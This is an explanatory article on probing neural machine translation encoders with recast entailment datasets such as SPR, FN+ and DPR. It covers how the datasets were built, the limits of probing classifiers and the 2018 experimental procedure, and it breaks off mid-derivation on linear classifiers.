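# Probing the Sentence Representations of Neural Machine Translation Encoders with Recast Entailment Tasks

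## Translation encoders, sentence vectors and entailment

Neural machine translation uses a single neural network trained on a large collection of sentences paired with their translations. The network turns each source sentence into a set of vectors (lists of numbers) and produces the translation from them. Nobody specifies what the numbers should stand for, and probing is one way to find out. A researcher takes vectors from a trained translation model, trains a small separate classifier on them, and measures how well it answers some question about the original sentences. If the question is whether one sentence follows from another, the probe tests for information about meaning.

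Poliak, Belinkov and colleagues (2018) designed such a test in *On the Evaluation of Semantic Phenomena in Neural Machine Translation* because many researchers claimed that translation models capture the meaning of sentences, which they found too broad. Their paper cites six works that make this claim from 2016 and 2017 alone. Earlier, in *Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks*, Sutskever, Vinyals and Le (2014) reasoned that translations tend to be paraphrases of their sources, so training a network to translate should push sentences with similar meanings towards similar vectors. As evidence, they plotted the vectors of a few phrases in two dimensions. The phrases clustered by meaning, and their vectors moved a lot when the word order changed but little when the phrases switched between active and passive voice.

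That is weak evidence for a claim about meaning in general. Meaning includes who acted deliberately, whom a pronoun refers to and which words could replace others. A vector might encode one of these and not the rest. Poliak and colleagues wanted to know which parts of meaning the vectors encode.

### From words to vectors

A translation model's encoder turns the source sentence into vectors, and its decoder produces the target sentence from them, one word at a time. Training adjusts both together so that the correct translation becomes more probable.

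Take the sentence "Berry rejoins WPP Group", which comes from the 2018 test data. The encoder starts by looking up a vector for each of the four words. A recurrent network then goes through the words in order, and at each position $t$ it combines the current word's vector $x_t$ with a running summary of everything before it:

$$h_t = f(x_t, h_{t-1})$$

The running summary $h_t$ is called the hidden state, and it starts as a vector of zeros. After one step it depends only on "Berry", after two on "Berry rejoins", and after four on the whole sentence. Neubig (2017) explains in *Neural Machine Translation and Sequence-to-sequence Models* that this last state can, in theory, encode all the information in the source. In practice, recurrent networks represent recent words better than distant ones. Developers therefore often use a long short-term memory network (LSTM) for $f$, which carries information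 across many steps more reliably.

They can also make the LSTM bidirectional by adding a second LSTM that reads from right to left, from "Group" to "Berry". Each direction ends in a last hidden state that depends on all four words, and Poliak and colleagues joined these states end to end to get one sentence vector. The forward state carries more information about the end of the sentence, and the backward state about the beginning. This works well for four words, but in a sentence of thirty, the middle words are far from both ends.

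In the earliest models of this kind, a single fixed-length vector was all the decoder got. Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014), in *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, suspected a bottleneck there and introduced attention. Their model keeps a vector $h_j$ for every source word, made of the forward and backward hidden states at that word. Before producing target word $i$, it computes a weight $\alpha_{ij}$ for each source word, with the weights adding up to one, and gives the decoder the weighted sum

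$$c_i = \sum_j \alpha_{ij} h_j.$$

When the decoder produces a Spanish verb for "rejoins", most of the attention weight can fall on the hidden state at "rejoins". On English-to-French translation, with training sentences of up to 50 words, attention raised the BLEU score (a measure of overlap with human translations) from 17.82 to 26.75. The gain was clearest on long sentences.

The 2018 encoders came from models with attention, whereas Sutskever and colleagues' argument concerned a model in which everything the decoder needed had to pass through one vector. As Bahdanau and colleagues pointed out, an encoder with attention no longer has to pack the sentence into a fixed-length vector, because the information can stay spread over the words. The decoder in Neubig's version still starts from the encoder's final state, but at every later step it also uses all the encoder's other states. The sentence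 vector in the 2018 test is therefore partly the researchers' construction. It is a reasonable place to look for meaning, but the model could also store meaning elsewhere.

### Entailment as a question about meaning

One sentence entails another if the second follows from the first. Linguists strictly require the second to be true in every situation where the first is. The datasets follow a looser standard. In *A Survey on Recognizing Textual Entailment as an NLP Evaluation*, Poliak (2020) quotes instructions for annotators to accept an inference that was "very probable (but not completely certain)". The task of deciding whether entailment holds is called natural language inference (NLI), or recognizing textual entailment in older work. The first sentence is called the context and the second the hypothesis.

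Two pairs from the same survey illustrate entailment. "Kessler's team conducted 60,643 interviews with adults in 14 countries" entails "Kessler's team interviewed more than 60,000 adults in 14 countries". "Boris Becker is a former professional tennis player for Germany" does not entail "Boris Becker is a Wimbledon champion". Becker did win Wimbledon, but the label depends only on whether the context supports the hypothesis, and many German professionals never won Wimbledon.

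Some datasets divide the pairs more finely, into three classes. Bowman, Angeli and colleagues (2015), in *A large annotated corpus for learning natural language inference*, showed crowdworkers a photo caption and asked for one sentence that was definitely true of the photo (entailment), one that might be true (neutral) and one that was definitely false (contradiction). For a caption about two dogs running through a field, the sample answers were "There are animals outdoors", "Some puppies are running to catch a stick" and "The pets are sitting on a couch". Multi-NLI (MNLI), a later and more varied dataset that Poliak and colleagues also used, has the same three labels.

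A good score on such a general dataset leaves open what kind of reasoning produced it. The Kessler pair involves comparing numbers; the couch sentence requires knowing that dogs cannot run and sit at once. Poliak and colleagues therefore relied mainly on three datasets that Aaron Steven White and colleagues had made in 2017 by converting existing semantic annotations into sentence pairs. Each dataset targets one phenomenon and has two labels, entailed and not entailed:

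- SPR (Semantic Proto-Roles) concerns the properties of participants in an event, such as awareness or volition. "Berry rejoins WPP Group" entails "Berry was sentient".
- FN+ (FrameNet Plus) concerns paraphrase. "Iran possesses five research reactors" entails "Iran has five research reactors".
- DPR (Definite Pronoun Resolution) concerns what a pronoun refers to. "Sara adopted Jill, she wanted a child" does not entail "Sara adopted Jill, Jill wanted a child".

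### Why a translator might need these distinctions

People can judge such pairs consistently, and Poliak and colleagues wanted any system that understands language to do the same. They also thought each phenomenon might matter to translation.

The paper's pronoun example is "The parent fed the child because she was hungry". The English word "child" doesn't specify gender, but a Spanish translator has to choose between *la niña* and *el niño*. The right choice is *la niña*, but the translator has to work out that "she" is the child, which takes some knowledge of why parents feed children. Not every DPR pair requires this. In the pair about Sara and Jill, both are women, so a Spanish translation can be the same whichever of them wanted a child. Training on a sentence like that doesn't push the encoder to work out who "she" is.

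Some languages mark volition grammatically. Tibetan and Sesotho use affixes, Hindi and Sinhalese use case, and Japanese uses auxiliaries. English mostly leaves it unmarked, apart from adverbs such as "intentionally", so a system translating from English into one of these languages may have to infer whether somebody acted on purpose. However, the 2018 encoders came from models that translated into Arabic, Spanish, Chinese and German, none of which is among the paper's examples of languages that mark volition.

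The argument for paraphrase comes from statistical machine translation, an older technology that explicitly aligned source words with target words. If such a system had no translation for a word such as "possesses", it could use its translation of a paraphrase such as "has". Neural translators have no alignment table to fill in this way, so the argument applies to them only loosely, although Poliak and colleagues cite work in which paraphrasing the target language helped a neural system.

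### From a score to a claim about content

Adi, Kermany and colleagues (2016), in *Fine-grained Analysis of Sentence Embeddings Using Auxiliary Prediction Tasks*, had already used classifiers to test sentence vectors for basic properties such as sentence length, which words were present and their order. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, probing work flourished between 2016 and 2019 and produced a rich catalogue of the information present in networks.

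To probe an encoder $E$ for entailment, a researcher computes the vectors $v = E(\text{context})$ and $u = E(\text{hypothesis})$ for each sentence pair. The probe is a classifier $g$ that predicts the pair's label from $v$ and $u$. The researcher trains $g$ on labelled pairs and measures its accuracy on held-out pairs. The weights of $E$ stay frozen during this training, because otherwise a good score might reflect what the encoder learned from the entailment training rather than from translation.

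The resulting accuracy has to be compared with a baseline, usually the accuracy of always giving a dataset's most common label. This majority baseline is 50% on DPR, about 57% on FN+ and about 65% on SPR. A probe accuracy of 65% is therefore well above the baseline on DPR but about equal to it on SPR.

Getting from such a score to a conclusion about the encoder takes four steps, and each has an assumption built into it.

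1. *The pairs require phenomenon X.* This assumes that no easier clue predicts the label. If the false hypotheses tended to be ungrammatical, a classifier could score well by detecting bad grammar.
2. *The classifier receives only the vectors.* Whatever it has to go on about a particular sentence came through the encoder. But the classifier also learns from thousands of labelled examples, and it may memorise which words go with which label, or compute X for itself from simpler information. The step assumes that it does little of this.
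3. *The classifier beats a proper baseline on held-out pairs.* This assumes that the baseline is as good as anything could be without X. The majority baseline often is not. In concurrent work, Adam Poliak and other co-authors trained a model on the hypotheses alone, and it beat both the majority baseline and the translation encoders on SPR, FN+ and MNLI. An encoder with random weights is another useful comparison, since even random features contain a good deal that a probe can decode, as Belinkov (2021) notes in *Probing Classifiers*.
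4. *So information about X can be read from the vectors.* This assumes that the classifier found X and not something that merely tends to accompany it.

That last assumption can fail. Adi and colleagues also probed vectors made by averaging the vectors of a sentence's words. The average is the same whatever order the words are in, so it doesn't store word order. Yet a classifier could tell which of two words came first 70% of the time, against a baseline of 50%. They suggest that some words tend to come before others in ordinary language, so knowing the words is enough for a decent guess.

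Even if all four assumptions hold, they show only that the information can be extracted. The translation model may never use it. *Probing the Probing Paradigm* (Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy, 2020) reports controlled synthetic tests in which a property could be extracted with high accuracy from networks whose task did not need it.

### Why a low score supports less

Once shortcuts are ruled out, a high score shows that the vectors encode a property, because a classifier has recovered it from them. A low score shows only that one classifier failed with one training set and one choice of vector, and a different setup might have succeeded. Adi and colleagues started from the premise that a property which no classifier can be trained to predict is not encoded, and immediately softened this to "not encoded in a useful way". Braun (2026), in *Excess Separability*, likewise puts little weight on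 a negative result, because it rules out only that a linear classifier can recover the property from the particular vectors the researcher extracted. A probe could also fail on pronouns because it had too few examples, since DPR has about 2,000 training pairs compared with 123,000 for SPR.

Poliak and colleagues hypothesized that if sentence vectors capture a phenomenon, they should be sufficient for good performance on the matching dataset. Taken literally, this only supports inferring from poor performance that the vectors don't capture the phenomenon. That inference is less reliable than the opposite one, from good performance to capture, because it requires the classifier to extract whatever information the vectors contain. The opposite inference needs a different premise, that good performance is impossible without capturing the phenomenon, which researchers can test by removing clues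 from the data and adding baselines.

Some authors give negative results more weight. *Representation in large language models* (2025) treats the failure of all attempted probes as strong but defeasible evidence that the information is missing. Ravichander and colleagues suggest that a negative result can be more meaningful than a positive one when the question is what a model relies on. I think both points are right, within limits, because a model cannot rely on information it does not have.

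Despite both points, a single failed probe is still hard to interpret, and attention makes it harder. Information missing from the two last hidden states may be in the states at "Berry" or "rejoins", which the decoder can access but the probe cannot.

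## Turning semantic annotations into entailment pairs

A probe for one aspect of meaning needs thousands of pairs whose labels all depend on that aspect. The Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus (SNLI), a photo-caption dataset by Bowman and colleagues, has about 570,000 pairs, but they mix many kinds of reasoning. In *Inference is Everything*, White, Rastogi and colleagues (2017) read 100 random SNLI pairs and found none whose label depended on what a pronoun referred to, so a model could do very well on SNLI and still handle pronouns very badly.

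FraCaS, a test suite from 1996, has the opposite problem. Linguists wrote its examples to cover particular phenomena, such as quantifiers and references to time, but there are only about 300, far too few to train a neural network. Asking experts to write hundreds of thousands more would be impractical.

White and colleagues reused large collections of sentences that people had already annotated with answers to questions about their meaning, such as whether a participant acted on purpose. A short program can turn each answer into a labelled pair. The original sentence becomes the context, what the annotator judged becomes the hypothesis, and the answer determines the label. This process, called recasting, takes little work once the annotations exist, but the pairs inherit the quirks of annotations designed for another purpose.

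### SPR: from a question to a statement

Linguists traditionally sort the participants in an event into roles such as agent (roughly, the doer) and patient (the one affected). David Dowty argued in 1991 that the roles in any short list lack clear boundaries. He proposed looking instead at properties, such as whether a participant caused the event, was aware of it, or changed because of it. The more agent-like properties a participant has, the more it resembles an agent.

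In *Semantic Proto-Roles*, Reisinger, Rudinger and colleagues turned these properties into questions that people without linguistic training could answer. Annotators saw a sentence with one verb and one participant highlighted. For "The antibody killed the virus", one question was "How likely or unlikely is it that the antibody caused the killing to happen?" Answers ran from 1 (very unlikely) to 5 (very likely), with 3 meaning "not enough information".

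White and colleagues converted each answer as follows:

1. The sentence becomes the context: "The antibody killed the virus."
2. The question becomes a statement, which serves as the hypothesis: "The antibody caused the killing to happen."
3. A rating of 4 or 5 becomes "entailed", and a rating of 1, 2 or 3 becomes "not entailed". The annotator gave this question a 5, so the pair is entailed.

The other questions about the same participant produce more pairs with the same context. The table shows Reisinger and colleagues' ratings of the killer in three sentences, with the label each rating would receive under this rule.

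| Context | Caused the killing | Chose to be involved | Was aware | Was sentient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She was untrained and, in one botched job killed a client. | 5, entailed | 2, not entailed | 3, not entailed | 5, entailed |
| The antibody then kills the cell. | 5, entailed | 1, not entailed | 1, not entailed | 1, not entailed |
| An assassin in Colombia killed a federal judge on a Medellin street. | 5, entailed | 5, entailed | 5, entailed | 5, entailed |

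The killer is the grammatical subject of all three sentences, and older annotation schemes give it the same role in each. Its properties still differ, which makes these annotations attractive for a test of meaning. The table also shows that using only two labels loses a distinction. The first sentence leaves open whether the woman was aware that she was killing her client, whereas the antibody was clearly unaware, but both pairs are labeled "not entailed".

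Most of the ratings come from one crowdworker, chosen by Reisinger and colleagues after a pilot study, who rated over 9,000 participants in close to 350 hours. The worker's average agreement with the five other most active pilot annotators was 0.576 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Using one annotator makes the data consistent, but it builds that person's habits into the labels. For example, the worker consistently rated companies as capable of awareness, so Ford was "aware" that Mazda makes a car for it. A probe has to learn this convention to score well, regardless of what the encoder represents about awareness.

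Reisinger and colleagues also left out verbs under negation or after words like "might", because in a sentence like "John didn't die" it's unclear whether to judge the verb or the whole sentence. SPR therefore tests only what can be inferred about participants in events that the sentence presents as real, not whether the encoder can tell that an event never happened.

Sources differ on the number of properties. White and colleagues give twelve in the text of their paper but list sixteen in its table, and Poliak and colleagues report results for sixteen. *An Argument-Marker Model for Syntax-Agnostic Proto-Role Labeling* gives eighteen for the original scheme. Sixteen fits the size of SPR best, because 154,607 pairs divided by sixteen is about 9,700, close to the number of participants that the annotator rated.

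However, that arithmetic is hard to reconcile with White and colleagues' statement that they removed answers marked "not applicable". The annotator could give this answer to a question such as whether a master's degree was stationary while someone earned it. Such answers were common. Of 1,546 participants that another resource labels as agents, the annotator considered the sentience question applicable to only 810. Removing all these answers should have left far fewer than 154,607 pairs, so many probably stayed in. They would then count as "not entailed", since the annotator could choose "not applicable" only after giving a rating below 3.

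### FN+: from a paraphrase to a hypothesis

FrameNet groups words by the type of situation they evoke, called a frame. "Obvious" and "clarity", for example, both belong to the frame Obviousness. To add more words to FrameNet, Pavlick, Wolfe and colleagues, in *FrameNet+*, used a database of paraphrases to replace one word at a time in its annotated sentences, producing 188,061 altered sentences. Three crowdworkers then rated each altered sentence from 1 to 5 for how well it kept the original meaning.

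Such ratings depend on the sentence. Replacing "open" with "free" scored 4.3 in "The facilities are open to public scrutiny" but 1.6 in a sentence about a museum that was open on Wednesday and Friday.

To recast these ratings, White and colleagues used the original sentence as the context and the altered one as the hypothesis. "So our work must continue" and "So our labor must continue" had an average rating of about 4, so the pair is entailed. "Friday had beautiful weather" doesn't entail "Friday had beautiful forecast". The rule for an average rating $r$ was:

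- entailed if $r > 3$
- dropped if $2.5 < r \leq 3$
- not entailed if $r < 2.5$

White and colleagues dropped the middle range because some of its sentences were ungrammatical and some didn't follow from the original. The range contains only two possible scores, 2.67 and 3, because averages of three whole numbers move in steps of a third. If they started from all 188,061 sentences, the rule still removed about 33,000 of them, or 18%.

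A rating of shared meaning is an imperfect substitute for an entailment judgement. "She bought a poodle" entails "She bought a dog", but a careful rater might mark the second sentence down because it loses some of the meaning. A rating can also be low for reasons other than word meaning, such as bad grammar. "Your support will help them go to work" is paired with the ungrammatical "Your support will allow them go to work", and the pair is labelled "not entailed". Raters also often disagreed. The average correlation between two raters was 0.49, although Pavlick and colleagues considered this good agreement.

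The two sentences in an FN+ pair differ in only one word, and sentences in the test set average 31 words. This makes FN+ a demanding test for a sentence vector in one respect, because the probe has to find the effect of that word in vectors that should otherwise be very similar.

### DPR: from a pronoun to its candidates

DPR started as a set of pronoun puzzles. Rahman and Ng (2012), in *Resolving Complex Cases of Definite Pronouns*, asked 30 undergraduates to write pairs of sentences called twins. The sentences in a pair share their first clause and their pronoun, but the pronoun refers to something different in each:

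- The bee landed on the flower because it wanted pollen.
- The bee landed on the flower because it had pollen.

"It" refers to the bee in the first sentence and the flower in the second. Both candidates also had to fit the pronoun grammatically, so a student couldn't write "she" where only one candidate was a woman. A second student checked every pair, and 941 pairs passed.

White and colleagues kept each sentence as a context and replaced the pronoun with each candidate in turn. The bee and the flower give four entailment pairs:

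| Context ends in | Hypothesis ends in | Label |
|---|---|---|
| because it wanted pollen | because the bee wanted pollen | entailed |
| because it wanted pollen | because the flower wanted pollen | not entailed |
| because it had pollen | because the bee had pollen | not entailed |
| because it had pollen | because the flower had pollen | entailed |

Suppose a classifier always resolves the pronoun to the subject of the first clause. It gets both pairs with "wanted" right and both pairs with "had" wrong, so it scores 50%, the same as guessing. The twins cancel out grammatical cues, so a classifier has to use information about bees and flowers to do better.

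Twins don't ensure that the classifier needs the context, though. The hypothesis repeats everything in the context except the pronoun, so a reader can often judge it alone. In another pair, "The bird ate the pie and the pie died" is absurd whatever the context. The answer is less obvious when the sentence is about two people. For "Chris was running after John, because he wanted to talk to him", the false hypothesis is that John wanted to talk to him, which is odd rather than absurd, but the hypothesis alone still allows a reasonable guess. DPR therefore largely tests whether the classifier can recognise a plausible event.

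### Size and quality

The recast datasets differ greatly in size. DPR is small because students had to write every sentence, while each sentence in SPR and FN+ yields many pairs. White and colleagues checked quality by drawing 100 random pairs from each dataset and from SNLI, then asking one annotator whether each label was correct and each hypothesis grammatical.

| Dataset | Pairs | Entailed | Not entailed | Correct labels | Grammatical hypotheses |
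|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPR | 154,607 | 34.80% | 65.20% | 94% | 92% |
| FN+ | 154,605 | 43.45% | 56.55% | 85% | 77% |
| DPR | 3,661 | 49.99% | 50.01% | 98% | 96% |
| SNLI | 569,033 | 33.41% | 66.59% | 91% | 96% |

By this check, SPR and DPR are about as reliable as a dataset with handwritten hypotheses. With only 100 pairs each, the small differences between these three datasets could be due to chance. FN+ is clearly worse on grammar and also has the lowest label accuracy, although sampling error alone means its true accuracy could plausibly be anywhere from about 77% to 91%.

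The errors came from both the annotations and the automatic conversion. One FN+ pair replaces "the other side of the wall" with "the other outboard of the wall" and is labelled "not entailed", which the annotator considered wrong. In SPR, the template produced "Me existed as a physical object". In DPR, replacing a pronoun gave "because the his waiter spoke Spanish".

If 15% of the labels in FN+ are wrong, a system that understood every paraphrase would score about 85%. A classifier could beat that only by learning a pattern in the errors. These errors matter more when comparing one encoder's scores on FN+ and DPR than when comparing two encoders on FN+.

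### The Diverse NLI Collection

The method soon spread to other kinds of meaning. In *Collecting Diverse Natural Language Inference Problems for Sentence Representation Evaluation*, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues (2018) recast 13 datasets into 570,459 pairs covering seven phenomena: event factuality, named entities, gendered pronouns, relations between entities, puns, sentiment, and inferences that depend on both a verb and its grammar. In the last case, for example, "Jo didn't remember to eat" entails that Jo didn't eat, while "Jo didn't remember that she ate" presupposes that she did.

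Event factuality concerns whether an event in a sentence took place. The original annotators had marked this for each event, and the template adds two hypotheses:

- The [event] happened.
- The [event] did not happen.

If the event took place, the hypothesis that it happened is entailed and the hypothesis that it didn't is not. Otherwise, the labels are reversed. For example, "I'll need to ponder" doesn't entail "The pondering happened". These pairs distinguish events that happened from events that didn't, which SPR doesn't do because its annotated verbs all describe events presented as real.

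For puns, the template also changes the context by adding a person with a randomly chosen name who heard the original sentence, as in "Kim heard masks have no face value". The hypotheses are that Kim heard a pun and that Kim did not. In one of the two source datasets, the puns came from a pun website and the other sentences from news and proverbs, so a classifier could do well by recognising the style of a proverb.

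Some conversions needed more human work. For relations between entities, the researchers took facts from Wikipedia's information boxes, such as a person's birthplace, and wrote 354 templates to express them. They then searched for sentences that mentioned both entities. Many of these sentences didn't support the fact. For example, a sentence might describe someone visiting a city without indicating that the person was born there. So annotators judged each pair. Crowdworkers also flagged ungrammatical hypotheses for removal.

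Named entities account for 56% of the collection's 570,459 pairs, while gendered pronouns account for only 464 pairs. Overall accuracy therefore mostly reflects named entities, and accuracy on each phenomenon separately is a better guide to what an encoder captures.

### Recasting in other languages

In November 2026, Keinan and Tsarfaty (2026), in *Lost in Translation, Found in Other Benchmarks*, used recasting for a different reason. The existing Hebrew entailment datasets were translations from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and more literal than text that people write in Hebrew. Keinan and Tsarfaty instead recast five Hebrew datasets for question answering, summarization and paraphrase into 173,460 pairs, which they call HEntailment. These pairs have three labels:

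- *Entailment* comes from the existing annotation. A language model combines a question and its correct answer into a statement, which the source passage should entail. Summaries and paraphrases already have a text that they should follow from.
- *Contradiction* comes from editing an entailed hypothesis, for example by swapping a name or changing a number. A language model then rejects edits that are ungrammatical or don't contradict the context.
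- *Neutral* pairs combine a context with a hypothesis from a different document on a similar topic.

Two native speakers labelled 315 pairs without seeing the automatic labels, and matched them 83% and 89% of the time. They agreed least with the contradiction labels, at 63% and 81%, possibly because some of those pairs are not strictly contradictory. In the paper's own example, the passage gives the inflation rate in 1952 as 66% and the edited hypothesis gives that rate for 1949, so both could be true.

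Recast Hebrew data and translated data are not reliable substitutes for each other. Keinan and Tsarfaty trained six generative language models on one kind and tested them on the other, measuring macro-F1, a score from 0 to 1 that weights the three labels equally. Training on HEntailment improved scores on a Hebrew translation of MNLI for three of the five sources, by 0.06 to 0.08 on average. When the models were trained on translated data and tested on HEntailment, the three that had been weakest without training gained 0.01 to 0.19, while the three strongest lost 0.26 to 0.29.

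These losses may come from a mismatch between what counts as "neutral" in MNLI and in HEntailment, rather than from translation. After training on the translated data, the strongest models labelled 59% to 75% of HEntailment's neutral pairs as contradictions, up from 2% or 3%. Crowdworkers wrote MNLI's neutral hypotheses after seeing the context, while HEntailment takes them from other documents. Keinan and Tsarfaty acknowledge that the two datasets define neutral pairs differently, but they did not test which definition is better.

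### Choices in recasting a new dataset

Recasting another dataset starts with choosing a template. Fixed wording makes properties easy to compare because the hypotheses differ in little else. White and colleagues thought the lack of variety was acceptable as long as the pairs covered the phenomenon. But a sentence such as "The asking caused a change in the IRS" is unlike most translated text, so an encoder may handle it badly for reasons unrelated to causation. Having a language model write the hypotheses, as in the Hebrew work, makes them more natural but gives the researcher less control over what else varies.

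The threshold determines what "entailed" means. On SPR, a participant who was "somewhat likely" to be aware counts as aware. For relations between entities, Poliak, Haldar and colleagues also used a five-point scale, but they accepted only the highest rating as entailment. The same degree of confidence can therefore get opposite labels in different datasets. Stricter rules give cleaner labels but leave less data. When the researchers kept only test pairs on which every annotator agreed, 761 of 3,670 remained. The remaining pairs are also likely to be the easy ones.

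Negative examples are harder to get right, because the way a researcher makes them can reveal the label. Keinan and Tsarfaty tested each of their editing rules by training a classifier to tell contradictions from entailments using the hypothesis alone. On one source, the classifier was right 98% of the time for contradictions made by negating the verb, so they dropped that rule and five others. For contradictions made by swapping one person for another, it was right 52% of the time, close to the 50% expected from guessing. DPR's negatives replace the pronoun with the wrong candidate. Recasting VerbNet, a dictionary of verb classes, works similarly. A template turns "Michael swatted the fly" into "Michael caused the swatting", and putting a participant in the wrong role gives a false hypothesis.

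Finally, the researcher has to split the pairs into training, validation and test sets. White and colleagues used an 80:10:10 split and don't mention keeping pairs with the same context together. This could matter a great deal for FN+, which has nearly 40 pairs for each of its roughly 4,000 original sentences. If the split is random, almost every context in the test set also appears in training, and the probe can learn things about particular sentences that don't generalise. Poliak, Haldar and colleagues put all the VerbNet example sentences from a verb class into the same set. In HEntailment, no context appears in both the training and test sets. For DPR, it makes sense to keep twins together, since a probe trained on one twin has already seen most of the other.

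## Extracting the vectors and training the classifier

The test requires a set of labelled sentence pairs, a trained translation model, a rule for turning each sentence into one vector, and a classifier. Poliak and colleagues chose a linear classifier, the simplest available, which limits what the probe can learn from a pair of sentences regardless of what the encoder has stored about them.

### The 2018 procedure

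1. *Train the translator.* Each model has a bidirectional LSTM encoder and a decoder with attention. It has four layers, a vocabulary of 75,000 words, and word vectors and hidden states of size $d = 500$. For Arabic, Spanish and Chinese, train on the first 2 million sentences of the United Nations parallel corpus. For German, use the data from the 2014 Workshop on Statistical Machine Translation. Leave out sentences of more than 50 words, train until convergence, and keep the version that does best on development data.
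2. *Freeze the encoder* and run the context and the hypothesis through it separately.
3. *Extract the sentence vectors.* From the top layer, take the forward LSTM's state at the last word and the backward LSTM's state at the first, and join them into one vector of 1,000 numbers. The context's vector is $v$ and the hypothesis's vector is $u$.
4. *Join the two vectors* into $(v, u)$, which has 2,000 numbers.
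5. *Train a linear softmax classifier* on $(v, u)$ and the labels, again without sentences of more than 50 words.
6. *Test on every pair*, however long its sentences are.

In step 5, the classifier computes a score $s_y$ for each label $y$ by multiplying each of the 2,000 inputs by a weight, adding up the results and adding a constant. The softmax function then turns the scores into probabilities:

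$$p_y = \frac{e^{s_y}}{\sum_{y'} e^{s_{y'}}}$$

Training adjusts the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which is the average of $-\log p_y$ for the correct labels. Poliak and colleagues tested each classifier trained on one recast dataset on the other two. They did not test classifiers trained on MNLI on the recast datasets, or the reverse, because MNLI has a third label.

Poliak and colleagues don't name the classifier's optimizer or the number of passes through the data, so anyone repeating the experiment has to choose them. The closest guide is *Evaluating Layers of Representation in Neural Machine Translation*, for which Belinkov, Màrquez and colleagues (2018) trained translation models of the same size on the same 2 million UN sentences. They trained their classifiers for 30 passes with the Adam optimizer at its default settings and kept the version with the lowest loss on development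 data. The code is public as *Analyzing Neural MT Representations*, under Yonatan Belinkov's username, boknilev. Its instructions give layer 2 as the default, so the top layer of a four-layer model has to be set by hand. For DPR, Poliak and colleagues list about 2,000 training pairs, 400 development pairs and 1,000 test pairs, whereas an 80:10:10 split would give about 2,900 for training.

The 50-word rule affects FN+ the most. Almost 10% of its test sentences are longer than 50 words, compared with 1% in SPR and none in DPR. Both the translator and the classifier are therefore tested on some FN+ sentences longer than any they were trained on.

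### What the training loss measures

Belinkov (2018), in *On Internal Language Representations in Deep Learning*, his doctoral thesis, connects the classifier's loss to information theory. Let $h$ be the vectors and $z$ the label. The mutual information between them is

$$I(h; z) = H(z) - H(z \mid h),$$

where $H(z)$ is the uncertainty about the label without the vectors and $H(z \mid h)$ is the uncertainty that remains with them. Belinkov describes training the classifier as an attempt to maximise this quantity.

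Training the classifier cannot change the information in the vectors, because the encoder is frozen. It only improves an estimate of that information. The classifier's expected cross-entropy can never be lower than $H(z \mid h)$, so $H(z)$ minus the cross-entropy is a lower bound on the information the vectors contain about $z$. If the classifier is too simple to use that information, the bound can be close to zero while the true value is high. Belinkov also raises the opposite concern, that a very strong classifier may find patterns that the translation model itself cannot use.

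### Which layer

Poliak and colleagues used the top layer because earlier work had suggested that higher layers focus on word meaning and lower layers on syntax. In that work, *What do Neural Machine Translation Models Learn about Morphology?* (2017), Belinkov, Durrani and colleagues probed two-layer encoders for parts of speech and word structure. The first layer did better than the second on these tasks, although adding the second layer improved translation. They inferred that the second layer helped translation in some other way, probably by representing meaning, but they didn't test this.

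The later study of layers did. Its classifier assigned each word one of 66 semantic tags, which separate uses that an ordinary part-of-speech tag lumps together. In "Sarah bought herself a book", for instance, "herself" is reflexive, and in "Sarah herself bought a book" it adds emphasis. A Spanish translator needs *se* for the first and *misma* for the second. These are the tagging accuracies for the three target languages that also appear in the 2018 entailment test with UN data:

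| Target language | Word vectors only | Layer 1 | Layer 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 81.9% | 87.9% | 88.3% |
| Spanish | 81.9% | 87.7% | 88.6% |
| Chinese | 81.8% | 87.7% | 87.7% |

Nearly all of the improvement comes from the first layer. The top layer adds less than one point for Arabic and Spanish and nothing for Chinese. The task is also about single words, and its classifier received the hidden state at the word being classified, whereas the entailment probe receives only the states at the two ends of the sentence.

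Belinkov's thesis tested a task closer to SPR. He trained classifiers to identify the relation between two words, such as whether "John" is the agent of "buy", and they did better with vectors from higher layers than from lower ones. For grammatical relations, the advantage was largest when the two words were far apart. The top layer is therefore a sensible default for questions about who did what. Trying all four layers would still take little extra compute, since the translator needs no retraining.

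### Why there is no obvious sentence vector

The choice of the end states has less support. Cífka and Bojar (2018) point out in *Are BLEU and Meaning Representation in Opposition?* that attention removes the single point in the network where a researcher could extract a representation of the whole source sentence.

Training also does little to make the encoder collect information about the whole sentence in one state. When the decoder predicts a word incorrectly, the gradient flows back through the attention weights to the states at individual source words. The decoder can get what it needs for the Spanish verb from the state at "rejoins", so the encoder doesn't have to carry that information forward to the state at "Group".

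Any information the end states hold about distant words is therefore partly a by-product, and training does not require it to be complete. Cífka and Bojar responded by building translation models with a single sentence vector. With an ordinary attention model, the researcher has to construct that vector, either from the end states or in one of two other common ways.

- *Mean pooling* averages the states at all the words. The code for the 2018 test includes this option.
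- *Max pooling* takes the largest value in each position of the vector. If the states at three words are $(0.9, -0.2)$, $(0.1, 0.4)$ and $(-0.3, 0.6)$, the result is $(0.9, 0.6)$.

Both use the states from the middle of the sentence directly, which seems to suit a model with attention better. But both have drawbacks on FN+, where one word changes in a sentence of about 31 words. Averaging gives the state at that word a weight of only about 1/31, although the change also alters the states around it. With max pooling, the change affects only the dimensions where an altered state had the largest value before the change or has it afterward.

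The best-known evidence for max pooling comes from *Supervised Learning of Universal Sentence Representations from Natural Language Inference Data* (Conneau, Kiela and colleagues, 2017), which trained sentence encoders directly on SNLI. A bidirectional LSTM with max pooling reached 84.5% on the SNLI test set, compared with 78.2% for mean pooling and 80.9% for a similar network that used its end states. But each encoder was trained together with its pooling method, so the one with max pooling could learn to put important information where the maximum would pick it up. A frozen translation encoder has not been trained to do this. In Cífka and Bojar's English-to-Czech models, choosing between end states and pooling changed average classification accuracy by less than one point.

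### What a linear classifier cannot learn

With two labels, only the difference between the two scores matters. It equals the log-odds of entailment:

$$s(v, u) = \log \frac{p_{\text{entailed}}}{p_{\text{not entailed}}} = a \cdot v + b \cdot u + k$$

Here $a$ and $b$ are lists of 1,000 weights each and $k$ is a constant. The product $a \cdot v$ is the sum of the numbers in $v$, each multiplied by its weight in $a$. The classifier predicts "entailed" when $s$ is above zero.

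Sileo, Van De Cruys and colleagues (2019) point out in *Composition of Sentence Embeddings* that this is a sum of two independent contributions, one from each sentence. No term depends on both sentences, although entailment is a relation between them.

Take two hypotheses $u_1$ and $u_2$ with the same context $v$. The difference between their scores is

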